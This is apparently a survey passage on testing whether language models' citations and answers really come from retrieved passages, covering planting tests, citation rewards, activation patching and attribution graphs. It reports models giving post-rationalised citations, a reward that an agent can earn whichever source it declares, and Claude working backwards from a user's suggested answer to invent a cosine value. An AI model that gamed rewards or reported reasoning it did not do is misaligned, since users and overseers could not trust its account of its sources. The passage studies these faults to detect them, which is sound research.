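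In one case, the agent recommended a suitable diabetes drug and wrote from memory that it reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

These figures come from a support check. Chen, Zhang and Cai also replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points for the agent before reinforcement learning and by only 5.2 points afterwards, which suggests that the trained agent relied less on the search results. When they rewarded a correct answer only if its citations supported every claim, unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and replacing the search results lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. The larger drop is good evidence that this agent depended more on the search results, although the irrelevant results may also have misled it more.

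#### What rewards for citations measure

Other developers reward citations directly, but usually for supporting the claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model judges whether the cited text fully, partly or not at all supports each claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar judge, whose instructions describe full support as a case where "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical". Rewarding near-identical wording could easily encourage the habit that the planting test detects.

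*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rewarding an agent for honestly reporting its source. The agent writes down what it remembers separately from what it finds by searching, then declares which of the two it used. It earns a reward if its answer matches the text from the declared source. A judge model found ungrounded reasoning in about 4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for Search-R1. But when memory and the search results agree, the answer matches both, so the agent earns the reward whichever one it declares.

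Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a training signal. A program would plant words from each of the model's answers in an uncited passage and penalise the model if the citation moved there. This would need little compute and no judge, but whether it would make citations more faithful depends on why they move.

### Misplaced citation or obedience

After planting, the altered passage contains the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation is right.

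In the Joker example, the cartoon summary still doesn't support the answer after the words are added, because the fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" names neither the role nor the film. But if the model had written "Germany's capital is Berlin", the four copied words would be the whole claim, and the altered passage would support it as well as the original passage does. Citing the altered passage instead would be odd but not incorrect. Khan and Bhuyan also always added the words at the end of the passage, so some citations may have moved because of the words' position.

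The first run shows that the model could write the sentence without the planted words, but not that those words played no part in the second run. It therefore doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's claim that the model "did not use" the cartoon summary. As in the neighbours example, two causes may both contribute even if either would have been enough. The model may have taken "Heath Ledger plays the" partly from the cartoon passage. If so, the passage influenced the sentence, and the new citation is unfaithful only because the passage doesn't support the claim.

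Wallat and colleagues assume that planting words doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and they note that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

The test can also miss citations that depend on matching words. The passage about Ledger contains his surname, "the Joker" and the title of the film, so it shares several words with the answer even after planting. A model that only matched words might well keep citing it. The 14.0% on Natural Questions is therefore the rate at which one edit moved citations, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

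### The marker and the answer

Even when a citation moves because of matching words, the answer may have come from the passage that the model first cited. The source of an answer and the method of placing its marker can vary independently:

| Source of the original answer | How the model places the marker | Likely result of planting |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | It cites the passage it used | Citation stays |
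| Passage 1 | It looks for matching words | Citation may move |
| Memory | It looks for the passage that best supports the answer | Citation stays |
| Memory | It looks for matching words | Citation may move |

In the second row, the model read the answer in passage 1 and cited that passage. The citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the passage supported the answer and helped cause it. The planting test would still count the citation as post-rationalised if the marker moved. Similarly, Wiley's belief that he had seen a roadrunner had a basis, even though he was wrong about why he held it.

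The third row shows the opposite case, a model that post-rationalises but still passes the test because planting a few words doesn't change which passage best supports its answer. Training with the proposed penalty would reward this model as much as one that cites what it used.

Abbas and colleagues' substitution test gives some reason to think that the second row is common. In that test, a Qwen model of the same size followed the altered passages for about 92% of the claims that received a label. If most answers in the planting test also came from the passages, many of the citations that moved must have belonged to such answers. But the two experiments used different questions, and a model that follows an altered passage may still have drawn its original answer from memory.

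Other findings suggest that models place markers partly by surface features. Van Dort and Heuss found that a different model tended to cite a document when the same name occurred in it and in the question. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels about who wrote the documents affected how Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 cited them. A marker may therefore not show which passage the model used, even when the answer came from one of the passages.

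A tester could combine planting with value substitution to check the answer and its marker together. Suppose the tester changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in passage 1 and adds the words "The capital of Germany is" to an article about tulips, without naming a city. If the model replies "The capital of Germany is Bonn" and cites the tulip article, it almost certainly took the city from passage 1 and put the marker on the wrong passage. If it replies "Berlin" and cites passage 1, the planted words didn't move the marker, but the city probably came from memory.

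## Swapping internal activations between two runs

Testers can remove, alter or plant text in a model's input and compare its outputs. These tests don't show what happens in between, which is what the Route condition is about. Anyone with a copy of an open model can record its activations, the numbers it computes while it answers, then overwrite some of them and let it continue. Researchers can swap activations between two runs of the same model to find out which ones an answer or a citation marker depends on.

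### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives a formula for this update. In slightly simpler notation, for the token at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

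Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list as it enters the layer. Each layer adds to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which collect information from this token and earlier ones, weighting some more than others. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

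Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so any effect a passage has on the next word must pass through some of them.

### Restoring a state and corrupting one

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that activation patching takes three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour being studied, such as a question with a relevant passage that leads the model to write a citation. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt that doesn't produce it, such as the same question with an irrelevant passage. In the third run, the researcher reuses one of these prompts but replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other run.

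Putting a clean state into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted state into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

Researchers often measure the behaviour by the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. For citations, the two tokens can be an opening bracket and a full stop. The usual score is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes:

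$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, where the bracket is about 55 times as likely as the full stop, and −2.0 in the corrupted run, where the full stop is about seven times as likely as the bracket. A researcher restores one clean state in the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2.5. The score is

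$$\frac{2.5 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean result, and 1 means it restored all of it. The score is not the probability of a citation. In this example, the two tokens are equally likely at a score of one third, and the bracket is more likely at any higher score.

An internal state can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace" together. An attention head passes on one word, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with the other. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's initial representation breaks the circuit. When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output repairs the circuit, but restoring the head or either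 word alone does not, because the other word is still missing.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the general pattern in terms of logic gates. Suppose two internal states, A and B, affect whether the model cites:

| How A and B combine | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Still no citation | Citation disappears |
| Either is enough | Citation returns | Citation stays |

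The bottom row has the same structure as the neighbours example, in which removing one reason at a time made both look irrelevant. Restoring one at a time shows that each is enough, but not which of them produced the original answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes this point mathematically: if several components each carry enough information to change the output, patching any one of them will change it, however dispensable that component is. For similar reasons, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing in both directions before calling a component *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

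### The components behind a citation marker

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching in both directions in their citation experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. They took single-fact questions from the PopQA dataset and wrote two one-sentence documents for each. The relevant document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The distractor was the same type of sentence about something else, with names of the same length in tokens so that the two prompts lined up. They instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document was irrelevant. They searched for the important components using only questions with one sentence structure, on which the model clearly preferred the citation bracket when given the relevant document and the full stop when given the distractor.

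The earliest important step was at the word "Uganda". The first-layer MLP added information to the representation of that name in the document, and the model then passed the result to the same name in the question. Swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break citing, even though the question's text was identical in both runs. That activation apparently encoded that the document had mentioned the same country.

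Many heads and MLPs in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, also contributed. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 alone removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. In the worked example, losing 60% would lower the logit difference from 4.0 to 0.4, leaving the bracket only slightly ahead of the full stop. Recovering 10% to 30% would raise it from −2.0 to between −1.4 and −0.2, with the full stop still ahead. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing depends on several conditions that must hold together, as in the top row of the table. They call the set of components an "attributional ensemble" that is easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

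They then multiplied the outputs of these components by a constant, to see whether they could repair mistakes:

- *Missing citations.* Strengthening the components that had helped to restore citing, by a factor of 1.2, produced more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers.
- *Spurious citations.* Weakening the components that citing had depended on, by a factor of 0.6, removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.
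- *All PopQA questions.* Strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. A factor of 1.1 gave the best balance.

The last result suggests that the scaling mainly changes how readily the model cites. This can help correct a model that cites too little or too much, but it doesn't make the remaining citations more faithful.

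Van Dort and Heuss also tested the same set of components, unchanged, on 6,808 multi-document questions from HotpotQA. The model originally cited all the required documents and no others in 0.1% of cases. Scaling the components by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%, and scaling them by 1.3 raised the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations from 4 to 124. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. The citation rates are somewhat too low because phrases such as "from Document 1" didn't count as citations. Strengthening the components evidently has some effect outside the simple prompts, but it comes nowhere near solving the harder task. Van Dort and Heuss don't report scaling randomly chosen components for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is specific to the ones they identified.

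### Does the marker depend on the answer?

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on citing. If a model cites a document because it took the answer from it, the citation marker should depend on that state. This finding is their main reason for suspecting that citing and answering are separate processes.

They also report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, which seems to conflict with this. These effects may arise because the model predicts the marker from the last token of the answer. By the final layers, every influence on the marker must reach that position, whatever the marker depends on, so late effects there don't show that the model uses the answer to determine whether to cite.

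The weak effect of the answer's own representation is harder to interpret, because patching can only detect the influence of something that differs between the two runs. With the distractor, the model was supposed to answer from memory, so if it recalled the capital correctly, it answered "Kampala" in both runs. Swapping one representation of "Kampala" for another would then do little, even if the marker depended heavily on which city the model had named. However, the two representations could still differ if they recorded whether the answer came from the document. If the model used such a record to determine whether to cite, the swap should have had a large effect. The result is therefore some evidence that the model does not use such a record, but it is not evidence against every connection between the answer and the marker.

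The choice of distractors limits what the experiment can show about name matching. A distractor for the Uganda question would be a sentence such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria". Since both documents are about capitals, patching could show whether the model checks the country, but not whether it checks that the document is about a capital. A document such as "Uganda is a large exporter of coffee" would test the second check. If the model cited that sentence for the claim about Kampala, it would be relying on the country's name alone.

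Matching names is also a sensible first step in looking something up. To find the capital of Uganda in a document, a model has to find the part about Uganda. The mark on "Uganda" in the question might therefore lead both to the answer and to the citation:

| What the match on "Uganda" leads to | Source of the answer | Is the citation faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the marker | Document | Yes |
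| Only the marker | Memory | No |

In the top row, the marker and the answer have a common cause, but the marker doesn't depend on the answer. The citation would then be a fairly good sign of where the answer came from, much as a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm it doesn't cause.

Van Dort and Heuss can't say which row is right, because they didn't trace how the model produced the answer. They name this as the next step. A researcher could use a document that gives a false capital, swap the same activation at "Uganda", and measure the false city's probability instead of the bracket's. If the swap changed both probabilities, the answer and the marker would have a common source. The planting test doesn't trace how the model produced the answer either.

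### Heads that read and heads that recall

Other researchers have studied the answer instead of the marker. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in reading the prompt or in recalling facts from training. In one example, a passage says Mike Tyson was a firefighter from 1980 to 1984, and the question asks what he has worked as. The model can answer "firefighter" from the passage or "boxer" from memory.

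They used a method that works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the model's components. For each head $h$, they compared its average credit $R_h$ in two situations:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_h(\text{false answer from a passage})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_h(\text{true answer without a passage})\bigr]$$

They labelled the 100 heads with the highest values "in-context" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric", in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters. They then disabled each group where it should matter most. In Llama, disabling 20 heads lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, and disabling 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Disabling random heads made little difference.

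The parametric and in-context heads were not fully independent. Disabling the parametric heads hardly affected answers from passages, and slightly improved them when the passages were false. But disabling the in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, probably because some of them process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore divided the in-context heads into task heads, which do this, and retrieval heads, which copy words from the passage.

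They tested these roles by intervening on the heads. In one experiment, which resembles patching, they took the outputs of parametric heads from a prompt about one person and inserted them while Llama answered a question about someone else. Llama's response contained the first person's details with a score of 39%, compared with 7% for random heads. In another, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and made the retrieval heads attend to the title. Llama reproduced it with a score of 93%, compared with 16% for random heads.

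Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the retrieval heads' outputs whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98, and the heads' attention pointed to the right word in the passage 84% to 97% of the time. These scores are far better than those of the methods Abbas and colleagues tried, although the models and data were different. But they trained the classifier on passages with false answers, so, like value substitution, it may not show what happens when the passage and the model's memory agree.

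In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used patching to compare how models answer from a passage and from memory. They wrote passages for 1,000 questions, such as where the Space Needle is. To make models answer from the passage, they replaced "Seattle" in it with a plausible alternative such as "New York". To make them answer from memory, they replaced "Seattle" with a dash. They then inserted activations from a run about an unrelated subject and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell.

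When the models answered from passages, patching about ten heads was enough to remove almost all of that probability. When they answered from memory, it took more than 30 heads, and the MLPs mattered more. This agrees with the finding in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs* that recall is redundant and distributed. It also means researchers can block a model's reading of a passage more easily than its recall from memory.

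Basu and colleagues also got models to answer from the passage instead of from memory. This worked for 92% of the questions when they multiplied the attention to the answer's position in the passage by ten, and for 68% when they disabled the main memory MLPs. They conclude that the two routes use components that overlap little, but six of the 14 heads they list for reading passages in Llama-3-8B are also among the 83 they list for memory, including the one at the top of the memory list.

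Their results also give a reason not to treat attention as proof of an answer's source. They identified an attention head that usually attends to the answer in the passage, which makes it a quick way to find the sentence an answer came from. But the same head still attended strongly to the dash when the model had answered from memory. The model may therefore attend to the right place in a passage and still take its answer from elsewhere.

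### Components that respond to a sentence

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARC-JSD, a method that compares activations without swapping them. It first removes each sentence of the context in turn (leave-one-out ablation) and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for its original response change. For the sentence with the largest effect, it then makes the same comparison at every attention head and MLP, using the logit lens to convert each component's output directly into word probabilities. The components that changed most were mainly in the middle and later layers.

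Removing a sentence may change a component's output without that change affecting the answer. Li and colleagues checked for an effect by disabling components. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads changed the response by 2.23 on their measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result varied widely (its standard deviation was 0.76), so some random sets probably changed the response about as much as the highest-ranked heads did.

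In another test, the researchers weakened the five highest-ranked heads and MLPs whenever they seemed to push the answer in the wrong direction. Qwen2-7B then contradicted a correct answer in its context 8.2% of the time, down from 13.4%, and remained almost as accurate on a measure of factual content. Weakening random components lowered the rate only to 12.7% and reduced accuracy. The test used 200 questions, so the improvement is about ten answers.

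Li and colleagues suggest that if no sentence has much effect, the system should report that it used no evidence. This would catch some answers that come from memory, but it would also produce a false alarm when two sentences state the same fact.

### Roles that change with the prompt

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that many heads don't keep a fixed role as reader or recaller, so sorting them into these two groups can mislead. The paper tested Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on questions about capitals, with a false capital given in the context in either a single sentence or a coherent paragraph. Disabling one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph, so the head had been suppressing the context's answer in the first case and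 supporting it in the second. Two of the four heads with the largest effects on the single-sentence prompts reversed in this way.

Interventions also interfered with each other. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the true capital a probability of only 0.03. Disabling the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24. Disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though disabling any one of them alone had helped. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, which may change what they do.

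Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that small changes in wording can change whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could change the rate of answers from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. In all the model families, the logit lens showed a clear preference for one answer over the other only in the second half of the layers. Because wording can have such a large effect, a list of components found with one form of question may be wrong for another, so researchers need to test Generality inside the model too.

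Some of the choice between sources may nevertheless be common to many subjects. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, averaged a model's activations over sentences that answered a question falsely and over irrelevant sentences containing the same false name. The difference between the averages, calculated from 27 kinds of fact, gave them a direction in which to push the model. Let $h$ be the activation at the false name in a new prompt, $v$ the difference and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. They replaced $h$ with

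$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 30$, Gemma2-2B correctly answered up to 66% of PopQA questions despite a false but authoritative sentence in the prompt, compared with almost none before the intervention. With $\alpha = -3$, it copied a name from a vague, irrelevant sentence up to 34% of the time. Farahani and colleagues call copying easier to induce because it took a much weaker intervention and worked at more places in the prompt, although it succeeded less often. A smaller model from another family responded much less in both directions.

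This shows that researchers can force a model to switch between the passage and its memory, but not which one the model uses without intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence before drawing conclusions about a mechanism: restoring the component's state should restore the behaviour, disabling the component should destroy it, the effect should recur on new examples, and patching unrelated states should not have the same effect.

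### Reading the route of an answer

Retrieval heads are plausibly part of the kind of path that the Route condition requires, because their outputs vary with the word in the passage and redirecting their attention changes what the model writes.

If a model could have answered "Berlin" from either passage 1 or memory, disabling the components that use one source may not change the answer, because the other source is enough. Other parts of the model may also compensate for a disabled component.

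A tester can avoid part of this problem by recording what the heads did in the original run. The recording would show whether the retrieval heads were already adding "Berlin" to the residual stream when the model first answered. Value substitution can't provide this evidence, because it tests a new run.

The classifier would still need to be tested on cases without conflict where the source of the answer is known, such as questions about invented countries, which the model can only answer from the passage, and questions without a passage, which it can only answer from memory. If the classifier labeled both kinds correctly, its label for "Berlin" would be more credible, though neither label might fit if the model uses both sources at once.

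Such a reading could help expose two of the three deviant cases about Berlin. If the passage only triggers recall, or if the model answers just because a passage is present, the retrieval heads should contribute little to the answer "Berlin". The model that looks for the largest city would probably pass, because its retrieval heads would copy "Berlin" from the passage just as they would in a model that had read the sentence correctly. To detect the mistake, a tester would have to find the internal state that determines which city the heads copy and check whether it represents being the capital or being the largest city.

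## Testing the whole route from evidence to answer

Patching one internal state can show that the state matters to an answer, but not what information from the passage reached it or what the model did with that information afterwards. To test a whole route, researchers need a hypothesis about its steps and an intervention whose result the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose a model receives three sentences about invented places, so that it can't answer from memory:

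- Ilse Brandt was born in Norland.
- The capital of Norland is Vark.
- The capital of Sudland is Brun.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where Brandt was born, and it answers "Vark". The model may have worked out that the country is Norland, stored that in an internal state *M*, and used *M* to find the capital. It could also have picked the first capital in the text.

### Methods for testing a route

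Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen intermediate step, called the mediator, from the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) gives the example of a drug that affects patients' health both directly and indirectly, by leading them to take aspirin. In a language model, the mediator can be an internal component such as a neuron.

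In the Brandt example, let $x$ be the prompt in which she was born in Norland, $x'$ the same prompt with "Sudland" as her birthplace, and $y$ the log-odds of "Brun" over "Vark". Then

$$\text{total effect} = y(x', M(x')) - y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = y(x, M(x')) - y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(x', M(x)) - y(x, M(x))$$

Suppose changing the birthplace raises $y$ from −4 to 4, a total effect of 8. If the researcher keeps the original prompt and changes only *M*, $y$ rises to 2, so the indirect effect is 6. If the researcher changes the prompt but holds *M* at its old value, $y$ rises only to −3, so the direct effect is 1. Most of the birthplace's influence therefore passes through *M*. The two effects don't have to add up to the total, because *M* and the other routes can interact.

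*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that activation patching measures an indirect effect. It also proves that patching every position in a layer always gives the total effect, because all information about the input reaches later layers through that layer. A perfect score from such a patch is therefore not evidence about the route from evidence to answer.

An indirect effect also includes everything the model does with *M* afterwards. Path patching, from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), isolates one connection by giving the new value of *M* only to a chosen receiver, such as the attention heads that read the sentences about capitals, while every other component receives the old value. If the answer changes to "Brun", the connection between *M* and those heads is enough to change it.

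Interchange interventions test whether a network implements a whole proposed algorithm. In the theory of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers match each step of the algorithm with part of the network, then swap that part's state between two inputs. If the network implements the algorithm, it should give the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two answers agree.

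For the Brandt question, the algorithm has two steps: find the country, then look up its capital. The researcher takes *M* from a second prompt, in which Brandt was born in Sudland and the capital of Sudland is Osk. Copying this *M* into the original run has a different result depending on what *M* carries:

| What *M* carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The country | Brun |
| The finished answer | Osk |
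| Nothing the model uses | Vark |

The hypothesis predicts "Brun", which is not the answer to either prompt. The model can reach it only by combining the country from one run with the list of capitals from the other. If both prompts had listed Brun as the capital of Sudland, the swap couldn't have shown whether the state carried the country or the answer.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations researchers can replace without affecting the model's behaviour. If *M* carries only the country, replacing it with its value from a prompt about anyone else born in Norland should still produce the answer "Vark". Researchers also replace activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left something out, perhaps a second route whose effect was outweighed when *M* was swapped.

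### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced routes through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often take part in several unrelated computations, so the researchers used a replacement model, described in their companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. This model substitutes 30 million "features" for the neurons in Haiku's MLPs, and many of the features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

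They used it to draw an attribution graph for each prompt, in which arrows show how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write the weight of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its influence on $t$.

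Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped the Texas step.

The replacement model only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

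The researchers then swapped the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

The experiment shows that Claude can use the state to find the capital. It is weaker evidence about how Claude produced "Austin", because the shortcut may also have been sufficient, which is the overdetermination problem again. Causal scrubbing could help by replacing the shortcut's activations with values from unrelated prompts and measuring how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

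The swap also doesn't show whether the California features already encoded "Sacramento". In the Brandt example, a researcher can check this by giving Sudland different capitals in the two prompts. That isn't possible here because Claude took California's capital from memory.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In another prompt, Claude had to work out cos(23423) and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and suggested 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 from the next step. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked this step to one decimal place would find nothing wrong.

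When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. By contrast, when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it correctly gave the square root of 64 as 8 whatever the user suggested.

The case resembles the pendulum example, in which a student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. If $c$ is the cosine and $a = 5c$ is the product, either can be calculated from the other. Claude's written reasoning goes from $c$ to $a$, but $c$ was based on a suggested value of $a$. The equation holds in both directions, so checking the arithmetic can't show which value came first.

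An intervention can test whether an answer was based on the evidence it cites. If Claude had really calculated the cosine, changing the user's suggestion would not have changed the result. Similarly, someone could mislead the student about the pendulum's period after she had measured its length and see whether she revised the length. Swain's theory has difficulty with the pendulum because it depends on what would have caused a belief if its actual cause had been absent, whereas the experiment with Claude changes a cause that was present.

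Claude's final answer is harder to classify. After writing 0.8, Claude may actually have multiplied it by 5. On McCain's theory, only direct causes count as bases, so if the suggestion influenced the final 4 only through 0.8, the 4 is based on 0.8 but not on the suggestion. A user who wanted an independent check would probably not be satisfied with that description.

Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they don't explain why Claude attended to the suggestion at all. This is a serious gap for testing citations, since attention carries information from a passage to the answer. For example, if a model looks for the largest city instead of the capital, its mistake is in where it attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. The original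 method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Later tracing and larger swap tests

Researchers have since made tracing less dependent on replacement models and manual labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced routes through a model's own MLP neurons and found that this gave as sparse a description as one common kind of learned feature (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph and describes each group automatically. Shen and colleagues convert the graph for each sentence of a model's written reasoning into a form comparable with the text, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

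Anthropic used an attribution graph to explain an error in Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but answered 48. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so training had rewarded the model for giving it. The graph traced "48" to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. In this case, the conflict was visible in the text. A graph would be more useful if the reasoning had also reached 48, because the text would then give no sign that the answer came from memory.

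Anthropic's researchers tested middle steps on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the model's activations that, on average over a thousand varied prompts, made the model more likely to produce that word then or later. They could exchange one concept for another by swapping the amounts of two such directions. If $h$ is the activation, $V$ contains the two directions and $c$ the amounts of each, the new activation is

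$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the model's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle concept produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a swap failed, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the direction may have captured too little of the concept.

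Swapping the direction for "spider" for the one for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". This suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment shows that a model can represent information without using it for every task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was detectable in its activations during both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. A researcher who finds "Berlin is the capital"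 represented inside a model therefore still has to show that the answer depends on that representation.

### When other components compensate

Disabling a component may have little effect even if the original answer depended on it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and co-authors disabled layers in a language model and found that later ones compensated. They describe this self-repair with a simple model. A component produces $x = u$, a later one adds $f$, and the output is

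$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Suppose a researcher disables the first component by setting $x = 0$. There are two ways in which $y$ can stay the same:

| | $f$ in the ordinary run | $f$ after disabling $x$ | Output in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

With erasure, the later component had been cancelling $x$ all along, so $x$ never contributed to the output. With self-repair, $x$ produced the whole output in the ordinary run, and the later component took over only when $x$ was missing, which hid the fact that $x$ was a real cause.

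A researcher can measure the compensation by disabling the component twice, first with all later components frozen at their original values and then with them free to change. Suppose the logit for "Berlin" falls by 2.0 in the first run and by 0.6 in the second. The component directly contributed 2.0 to the original answer, and later components restored 1.4 of that when it was disabled.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied the effect further. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related process in undisturbed models. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions, which averaged about −0.2 on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1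 (opposite). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove unsuitable ones. On this interpretation, a representation of "Berlin" in one layer might be only a candidate that the next layer removes. A claim about a route therefore needs evidence that the representation lasts long enough to affect the output, or that another component uses it before it disappears. Numbers and dates were among the tokens with the most corrections, which complicates tests of factual answers.

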